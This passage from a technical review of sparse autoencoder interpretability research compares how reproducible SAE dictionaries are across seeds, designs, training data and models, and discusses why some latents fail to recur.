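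Peng and colleagues' simulations also had eight active features, including some in parent–child families, but gave very different results. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 8 on about a billion samples in 512 dimensions, with 3,072 or 4,096 true features. They measured the share of each SAE's latents that had a close match, by activation pattern, in every larger SAE. In their main setting, this share was between 92% and 99% for widths from 128 to 2,048.

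So not all SAEs trained on superposed features end up in the diffuse phase. The two studies differ in SAE design, number of dimensions and amount of data, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time between the two setups. TopK alone is not enough, since it did poorly on Nelson and colleagues' signed data. Plascencia's runs also show that reconstruction error, which people routinely use to judge an SAE, can be close to zero when the dictionary is almost entirely wrong.

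### From synthetic data to a real network

Every synthetic test starts from a finite list of true features that add up linearly, with only a few active at a time. The tests can show whether training finds such a list, but not whether a language model has one. If a network represents some properties as curves or in another form that is not a sum of fixed directions, there may be no correct dictionary to recover, and so nothing against which to compute a score like the 0.97 reached on synthetic data. The researcher also knows the number of features and the true *k* in advance, and most of the successful tests set the SAE to match, whereas both have to be guessed for a real network.

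Even the ranking of methods can change between synthetic data and a real model. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder reached an agreement of 0.999 on synthetic data but 0.80 on Pythia-160M, slightly below the 0.81 of the plain TopK SAE it was meant to improve on. It reconstructed the activations more accurately than any other design they tried, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the result. They suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle.

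## How much two dictionaries trained from different seeds share

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers compare independently trained dictionaries. The overlap they report ranges from 30% to more than 90%. Much of that range reflects real differences between SAEs, but some comes from how researchers count shared features.

### Counting matches

Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each. Each cell of this made-up table gives the decoder cosine of two latents, one from each SAE, followed by the cosine between their detectors (the *encoder cosine*).

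| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.65 |

*Nearest matching* pairs each latent of A with the latent of B that has the highest decoder cosine. The highest cosines for A's three latents are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.90. All three pass the usual threshold of 0.7, so the overlap is 100%, even though A1 and A2 are both paired with B1 and B2 has no partner. Some researchers skip the threshold and report the average of the highest cosines, which is 0.87 here.

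*One-to-one matching* with the Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total cosine of 2.25. The next best matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of only 1.75. Because A2 and B2 have a cosine of 0.40, the overlap falls to two latents out of three, or 67%.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They run the algorithm once on the decoder cosines and once on the encoder cosines. A latent counts as shared only if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example, the two pairings agree, but A3's encoder cosine is 0.65, so only A1 is shared and the overlap is 33%.

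Song and colleagues average the similarities of one-to-one matches instead of applying a threshold. This is the agreement score from the synthetic tests, which they call the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For the example it is (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75. The same pair of dictionaries can therefore have an overlap of 100%, 67% or 33%, or a score of 0.75, depending on the measure.

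All of these measures describe a pair of dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead score each latent separately. They train many SAEs that differ only in their seed and choose one as the anchor. The *reappearance probability* of a latent in the anchor is the fraction of the other SAEs that contain a match for it, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A2 has such a match in B. If it also had one in only one of three further SAEs, its reappearance probability would be 2/4, or 0.5. Latents at 0.95 or above are *stable*, and latents at 0.05 or below are *unstable*. The average over all latents is the expected overlap between two runs under nearest matching.

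On real SAEs, the choice between nearest and one-to-one matching makes less difference than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of latents either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave sets of matched latents that were 98% the same. Nearest matching also takes much less computation, because the work for the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that one comparison of SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

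The threshold matters more. EleutherAI chose a cosine similarity of 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. This is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that two latents at that threshold mean the same thing.

Song and colleagues tested the link between cosine and meaning on two SAEs for Pythia-160M. They had GPT-4.1 describe each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and there were exceptions. In one pair from the middle group, both latents responded to the word "yellow". A low cosine usually means that the second dictionary has no equivalent latent, but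 sometimes the equivalent exists and points in a different direction.

### From two runs to nine

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block (MLP) in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the starting weights. The matched pairs formed two clusters by cosine similarity, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated latents. By the strict test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

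Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs to see whether the missing latents would appear in them. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 58% chance of being absent from each of the others, that figure would be only about 1%, so the same latents must be failing to match repeatedly.

The share of latents found in only one SAE was still falling slowly with nine SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique however many SAEs one trained, but it extrapolates from only nine.

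Overlap was lowest in the largest model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, where SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they increased the width or *k*, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earlier layers and the last one.

EleutherAI's earlier blog post gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 53% of them, and adding a third SAE reduced the share found in only one from 47% to 35%. The model, layer, text and threshold are the same in both accounts, so the 11-point difference in overlap is a reason not to rely much on the exact figure. The abstract for the ICLR 2026 (a machine learning conference) version of Paulo and Belrose's paper still gives 30% for Llama.

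#### Earlier reports of high overlap

Before this work, SAEs had seemed much more reproducible. According to Paulo and Belrose, two studies from 2024 found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents across seeds, one by Leask and colleagues and the other, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Braun, Taylor and colleagues.

Paulo and Belrose say the earlier SAEs were smaller and used the ReLU design, but the difference in size is not clear-cut. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia experiment, although only about 26,000 were still firing in one SAE they examined closely. They also measured similarity by the average cosine under nearest matching, which is more lenient than the strict test.

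Even among ReLU SAEs, the training objective mattered. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained to preserve the network's final output, rather than to reconstruct its activations, were not robust across seeds.

The design of the SAE seems to explain part of the contrast. When Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2, the ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than the TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, also overlapped more than the TopK ones.

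### Ninety-six runs

Nine SAEs are too few to tell a latent that reappears in 2% of runs from one that reappears in 10%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They took the activations from layer 7 of the *residual stream*, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE trained on a billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

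A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs, and as unstable if it reappears in at most four. In this main setting, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The average reappearance probability across all latents was about 0.75, so the remaining 38%, which turn up in some runs but not others, must have averaged about 0.6.

The vocabulary is only partly fixed, since about half of the entries would be in almost any dictionary trained this way. Identifying that half from a single run requires a further method for predicting stability.

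Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of thresholds. So the agreement between SAEs for the trained network depends on that network's activations, not just on the SAE training procedure.

#### The design of the SAE and its sparsity

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs at a fixed layer and width. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of *k*. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

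| SAE design | Active latents (*k* or L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
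| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, a higher *k* improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in SAEs trained on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a lower *k* allows fewer different solutions.

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable here, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately at a similar number of active latents. Worse reconstruction cannot fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents has nearly the same explained variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but its share of stable latents is more than 14 percentage points higher.

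Dictionaries that are equally accurate can differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, but has only a third as many unstable latents. TopK and BatchTopK give almost identical results, so it seems to make little difference whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with other thresholds. A stricter threshold lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every design, but ReLU remains the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which stay close together.

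#### Model, layer and width

The next table shows how TopK SAEs fared on three models. Each cell gives the unstable share followed by the stable share.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 6.6% / 44.0% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
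| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% / 42.1% | 10.9% / 55.8% | 4.9% / 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% / 46.1% | 7.7% / 52.7% | 11.4% / 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% / 65.3% | 2.7% / 64.7% | 2.1% / 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% / 56.3% | 1.2% / 54.8% | 2.4% / 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

The entry for GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents has the same model, layer and width as the main setting, but its shares are 8.0% and 44.7%, while the main setting's are 9.8% and 52.2%. Differences of a few points between cells may therefore mean little.

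Stable latents make up 32% to 68% of the dictionary, depending on the setting. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, unstable latents become rarer in deeper layers. Gemma-2-2B is the largest of the three models in this comparison and has the fewest unstable latents, so the low overlap on Llama 3 8B doesn't reflect a general rule that larger models give less reproducible dictionaries.

The effect of width is less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowers the stable share in seven of the nine rows but raises it in layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia. The unstable share rises in five rows and falls in four. Layer 7 of Pythia stands out because almost half its latents are unstable at the largest width, compared with about a tenth at half that width.

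The number of stable latents, those that another run would reproduce, can grow even when their share falls. For layer 7 of GPT-2, the share falls from 44.7% of 16,384 latents to 43.2% of 65,536, but the number almost quadruples, from about 7,300 to about 28,300.

### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

More training reduces the disagreement between seeds, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training in their main setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training lowered it by less than two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Undertraining therefore can't account for all of the disagreement, at least for this SAE.

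Song and colleagues likewise found that PW-MCC rose throughout training on Pythia-160M. For some designs, including BatchTopK, it was still rising when training ended after about 244,000 steps.

People who train SAEs usually monitor reconstruction quality, which improves much sooner. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. To measure reconstruction, they replaced the network's activations with the SAE's output and checked how well the network still predicted the next token. A score of 1 means the network predicts as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than with the activations set to zero. BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 lower than their references. With 25 million tokens, the gap was 0.002.

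The latents were nowhere near as close. The table gives the share that passed the strict test against the reference.

| Model | SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
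| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference SAE while sharing hardly any latents with it. If training stops once the reconstruction looks good, the SAE will be usable, but its latents would still change considerably with more data.

Counting only the latents that pass the 0.7 threshold misses some of the progress during training. For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of latents passed at 0.7 after 50 million tokens, but 49.5% passed at 0.5 and 72.8% at 0.3. On Gemma-2-2B, matching by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK latents after 5 million tokens, when the average decoder cosine was only 0.454. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that latents have a recognisable counterpart well before they closely resemble it.

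#### A possible shared starting point

These figures may not measure the effect of the seed. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs of latents as examples, and in two of them both latents have the same number, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. A latent's number is arbitrary, so even one such match among three examples would be very unlikely if the SAEs, which have at least 16,384 latents, had been initialized independently. The simplest explanation is that the runs started from the same weights.

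If both SAEs started from the same weights, the table isolates the effect of the data, and SAEs that also started from different weights would probably overlap less. Some of the early agreement could also be left over from the shared starting weights. The two latents numbered 2782 have an average cosine below 0.2. One responds to the word "average", and the other to mathematical formatting. Unrelated directions in a space this large have cosines close to zero, so a slight remaining similarity from a common starting vector could be enough to pair them.

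The same effect might explain the ReLU SAEs' lead at 5 million tokens. Latents that stop firing early hardly change afterwards, so they could stay close to their shared starting point and count as matches.

Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem in another team's work, which matched SAEs from neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, so the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

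### Changing the training text

The comparisons across seeds all used the same text for every run. Different text changes the dictionary more than a different seed does. For TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 12,288 latents and *k* = 16, nearest matching found a counterpart for about 55% of latents when only the seed changed. When the seed stayed the same and the text changed, the figures were much lower:

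| Text collections | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories consists of simple children's stories, and the others are broad collections drawn largely from the web. It makes sense that TinyStories produces the most unusual dictionary, since its stories contain few legal citations and little computer code for latents to represent. But even the dictionaries trained on two broad collections shared less than a third of their latents.

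Changing the design or the sparsity affected the overlap less than changing the text did. With the text fixed, SAEs of different designs matched on 43% to 60% of latents, and SAEs with *k* = 16 and *k* = 64 matched on 33% to 43%. On OpenWebText, the overlap between two seeds fell from 83% to 66% to 55% as the width grew from 3,072 to 6,144 to 12,288 latents.

The SAEs still reconstructed activations from the other collections reasonably well, so good reconstruction did not require the same dictionary. The same was true when the amount of training data varied. A dictionary therefore describes how a network represents a particular body of text, and any shared vocabulary would be specific to that text as well as to the network.

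### Why the published figures disagree

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable, whereas Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs don't find a universal set of features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each model. The table gives their PW-MCC scores for six designs. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains a series of dictionaries, each containing the smaller ones.

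| SAE design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

#### A score of 0.80 and an overlap of 30%

An average and a count above a threshold can differ widely. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the score would be 0.69, but the overlap at a threshold of 0.7 would be zero. This explanation has a limit, though. If only 30% of pairs reached a decoder cosine of 0.7, the average would be below 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, even if those pairs matched perfectly and the rest fell just short of 0.7. A dictionary with a score of 0.80 must therefore have more than 30% of its latents above the decoder threshold.

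For the TopK SAE on Pythia, Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can have reached 0.7. Together with the average score of 0.82, these counts imply that more than half did. That is consistent with the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. It is higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, though they required the encoders to match too.

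The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose used two to eight times as many latents as Song and colleagues' SAE for Pythia, and trained on MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. But they also used 16 times as much training text for Pythia, which should have raised the overlap.

Song and colleagues also selected their settings for agreement, trying six levels of sparsity for each design and reporting the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia the best TopK setting was *k* = 20, the lowest they tried, which fits the finding that agreement falls as *k* rises. An SAE tuned for reconstruction will probably score lower than theirs.

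Choosing *k* this way has its own risk. In a synthetic test with 40 true features, eight active at a time, Song and colleagues found that recovery was best at *k* = 8 and dropped sharply at lower values. They warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean the SAEs consistently find the same incomplete set of features.

Rare latents lower both kinds of measure. In the TopK SAE on Pythia, the 33 most active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their counterparts. The 127 least active, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. If a wider dictionary uses its extra latents mainly for rare patterns, its overlap will fall even if the common latents match as well as before.

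#### Whether ReLU SAEs are more stable

It is harder to explain why the studies rank designs differently. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but ReLU SAEs came last in Song and colleagues' table.

Dead latents, which never or almost never fire, could account for much of this. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more of them than their TopK SAEs, and that the cosines of the ReLU pairs peaked near zero. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. If a dead latent's direction is essentially random, its best match among 16,384 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15. If the live latents matched with an average cosine of 0.9, about 57% of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the overall score down to 0.47. That share is high but not implausible for this design, since about 44%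 of the latents were dead in the ReLU SAE that Braun and colleagues examined.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, which may be one reason their ReLU SAEs did so well. They also compared designs at similar numbers of active latents, whereas Song and colleagues picked the best setting for each design separately. For ReLU on Pythia, the best setting Song and colleagues found was the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher.

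The choice of network may also matter. Both studies that favour ReLU compared the designs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on one of their networks and 0.74 on the other, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another. Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs matched their references better than BatchTopK ones on both Pythia and Gemma, but this is weak evidence about seeds because the SAEs may have shared a starting point. A direct test would be to train both designs on the same network from different seeds and compute both measures, with and without the dead latents.

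## What the entries that fail to recur represent

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about a tenth of the latents reappeared in almost none of the other runs. Such a latent might be noise left over from training, a real feature that the other dictionaries missed, or one of several ways to describe something that every dictionary covers. Someone building a reference vocabulary could delete noise, and could add missed features by merging dictionaries or training a larger one. But if the same content has many equally good descriptions, individual latents are the wrong unit to catalogue.

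### Unmatched latents with good explanations

Paulo and Belrose checked whether latents without a counterpart make sense to a reader. For each latent in two SAEs for Pythia 160M, they showed a language model 40 examples of text that activated it and asked for a short explanation. The model then had to use the explanation to tell 100 passages that activate the latent from 100 that don't. Guessing would give a *detection score* of 0.5, and the average was 0.72. Latents that turned up in more of their nine SAEs scored higher on average, but many that turned up in only one also scored well.

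In each of these pairs, the latent from the first SAE has a good explanation and no close counterpart in the second.

| Similarity | Latent in the first SAE | Score | Its partner in the second SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.865 | Short strings of characters inside longer words | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other common words in legal language | 0.91 | Punctuation and short linking words | 0.46 |
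| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation | 0.49 |

Paulo and Belrose picked pairs in which the first latent scored well and the second badly, so the table shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are. The partners also don't show how the second SAE handles legal citations. One-to-one matching assigns every latent a partner, so a latent without a real counterpart gets whatever is left over. Several other latents in the second SAE might together cover Supreme Court citations.

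The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. But many unmatched latents fired more often than matched ones. In its blog post, EleutherAI interpreted these frequently firing, unmatched latents as a sign of feature absorption, with each seed giving different special cases their own latents. The later paper argues that absorption is probably not the main cause, because it gets worse with longer training, whereas the overlap between seeds improves.

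### Good explanations from an untrained network

A high detection score is weaker evidence than it looks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE with a similar test, in which a language model judges whether the right words in a passage are highlighted. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random networks came close to those for trained ones.

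A network with random weights still gives a word similar activations each time the word occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and the latent will be easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues replaced every occurrence of every word with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance. Latents from the random networks also tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

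In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, latents could also get high detection scores, although most latents were unstable. A latent can therefore have a convincing explanation and fail to recur even when the network has no learned features for it to represent. The Supreme Court latent's score of 0.865 shows that it tracks a real pattern in the text, but not whether Pythia uses that pattern.

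### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B explain the latents of one SAE from their main experiment. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The explanations of unstable latents more often described a word's spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word or "cran" in "cranberries" and "cranium". Explanations of stable latents more often described features such as the phrase "so as to", reflexive pronouns, or negations like "no longer".

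The next table gives the percentage of explanations that contain certain words, grouped by how often the latent reappeared. It includes only latents with a detection score above 0.7.

| Word in the explanation | Under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9 | 20.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| "starting" | 27.6 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| "phrase" | 4.1 | 20.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
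| "construction" | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

The difference is large enough that GPT-5, given only the explanations, correctly sorted 88% of a balanced test set. Much of the change occurs between the first two columns, so the emphasis on spelling is found mainly in latents that almost never reappear.

Most latents for word fragments are still stable, because stable latents are much more numerous overall. About 740 stable latents have "substring" in their explanation, compared with about 400 unstable ones. Most unstable latents are also intelligible, since at least 1,020 of the SAE's roughly 1,600 scored above 0.7.

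### Masking unstable latents

To measure how much the unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen groups of latents to zero. They zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average rates, this more than compensates, since four unstable latents fire on a combined 0.72% of tokens and one stable latent fires on 0.44%. They repeated each test with ten random draws.

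Masking the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking a quarter as many stable latents lowered it much more. Gerasimov and colleagues then fed the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing many unstable latents harmed prediction modestly, and removing far fewer stable ones harmed it considerably more.

This is partly because stable latents are more likely to have very strong activations. The test matches the groups roughly by how often they fire, not by how strongly, so a stable latent may contribute more each time it fires.

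Unstable latents do contribute a little to reconstruction, however, which pure noise should not do. Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE from latents that had reappeared in many runs and trained it further. Some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Whether other runs missed the same features

If a network has more features than the dictionary has room for, each run may learn a different selection of the rare ones. Peng and colleagues therefore think SAEs can disagree even if the network has a fixed set of true features. Their theory guarantees recovery only for the most common features.

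This explanation implies a large stock of rare features. Suppose each run has 1,600 places left for them and fills these at random. A given feature will then reappear in fewer than 5% of runs only if there are more than 32,000 candidates, about twice the number of latents in the whole dictionary. That is possible in a language model, where names and word fragments alone could supply thousands. The low firing rates are also consistent with this explanation.

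A wider dictionary would then have room for more of the candidates, so the unstable share should fall. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison across widths, however, it rose about as often as it fell. Missed features may still account for many unstable latents, because a wider dictionary also learns rarer features, and runs can differ in which of those they learn. But these results don't favor this explanation over others.

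### Different directions in the same region

Two dictionaries can also cover the same content with different latents. For example, an SAE can represent a whole plane with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart, because any point in the plane is a combination of two of these directions with no negative weights. If all three turn by 60 degrees, they cover the plane equally well, but each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. A comparison at the usual threshold of 0.7 would therefore find no matches.

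The simplest version of this ambiguity occurs in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input without any sparsity limit. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that all the best solutions for a given sample share one subspace, and that the training procedure determines which coordinates describe it. Sparsity normally removes much of this freedom in an SAE, but may leave some in particular regions.

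Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a region in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions a group of decoder vectors fills, using its *effective rank*. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the group's singular values, which measure its spread along perpendicular axes, divided by their sum, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

An even spread across two axes gives an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In groups of equal size, the unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 620 for the stable latents.

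The directions of individual unstable latents change from run to run, but they tend to fall in the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable latents in one SAE described the unstable latents in another almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did. A simple classifier given only a latent's decoder vector could also predict whether the latent was unstable, with an F1 score of around 0.7, where 1 is perfect classification. It worked about as well on a different seed.

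That part is large, however, so some overlap would occur by chance. Any 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains about 65% of the squared length of a random vector. The stronger evidence is that the two sets of axes work about equally well. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in several hundred dimensions is also little help to someone who wants to look it up.

#### A synthetic model with a crowded plane

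To check that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had random directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, on average 1.6 of them from the plane. They then trained TopK SAEs with several different seeds on these activations.

The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, and the matching latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and resembled the true directions much less closely. Features crowded into a plane violate the spark condition, so an SAE can reconstruct a point there from features other than the ones that produced it.

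Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the 25%, though. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, which counts as a match. If each SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, nearly all of them would have a match. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix its features with ordinary ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces from different seeds were more alike than expected by chance, which is consistent with such mixing.

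The original 20 features were still partly recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contribution of the stable latents and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the latents were. So in this model the unstable latents are an alternative description of the plane, and the SAE has also missed real features. The method requires knowing the number of features in advance, and putting the improved directions back into the SAE did not improve reconstruction.

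Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that ambiguity within a shared region is enough to make latents unstable, but they caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

An example from physics suggests that groups of latents can have more reproducible effects than single ones. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network that estimates the size of its own errors. Removing one family of latents lowered the estimate by 0.085 to 0.093 on a logarithmic scale in all four SAEs. Removing a single latent of this kind lowered it by 0.059 in the reference SAE, but by only 0.011 and 0.015 in two others.

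### Continuous concepts

A dictionary of separate directions is poorly suited to concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or age. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B represents several of these concepts along curves or surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. When they moved an activation gradually from one day's average to the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the position on the circle affects the model's output.

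An SAE can represent such a circle in two ways. It can *capture* the circle with a few latents that span its plane, so that the same latents represent every day at different strengths. Or it can *tile* the circle with latents that each fire on one part, such as a single day. Both allow accurate reconstruction. Another run could rotate the spanning latents or divide the circle at different points, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why dictionaries trained from different seeds should be expected to differ.

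None of the five SAE designs they examined did either cleanly. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents overlapped, an outcome they call *dilution*. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that responded to the decade. A label for one of these latents would be accurate but would give little idea of how the network represents years.

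In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With many more, it used redundant latents for each point. This may be one reason TopK dictionaries become less stable as *k* rises, although they did not measure stability across seeds in that test.

In a comparison of SAEs for Llama, decoder directions matched poorly, but patterns of latent activity matched well on inputs from a single manifold. The SAEs differed in design, so the comparison doesn't directly measure seed dependence. The activity test is also fairly easy to pass. For example, when the manifold is a circle of weekdays, any set of latents that tracks the day will produce similar patterns.

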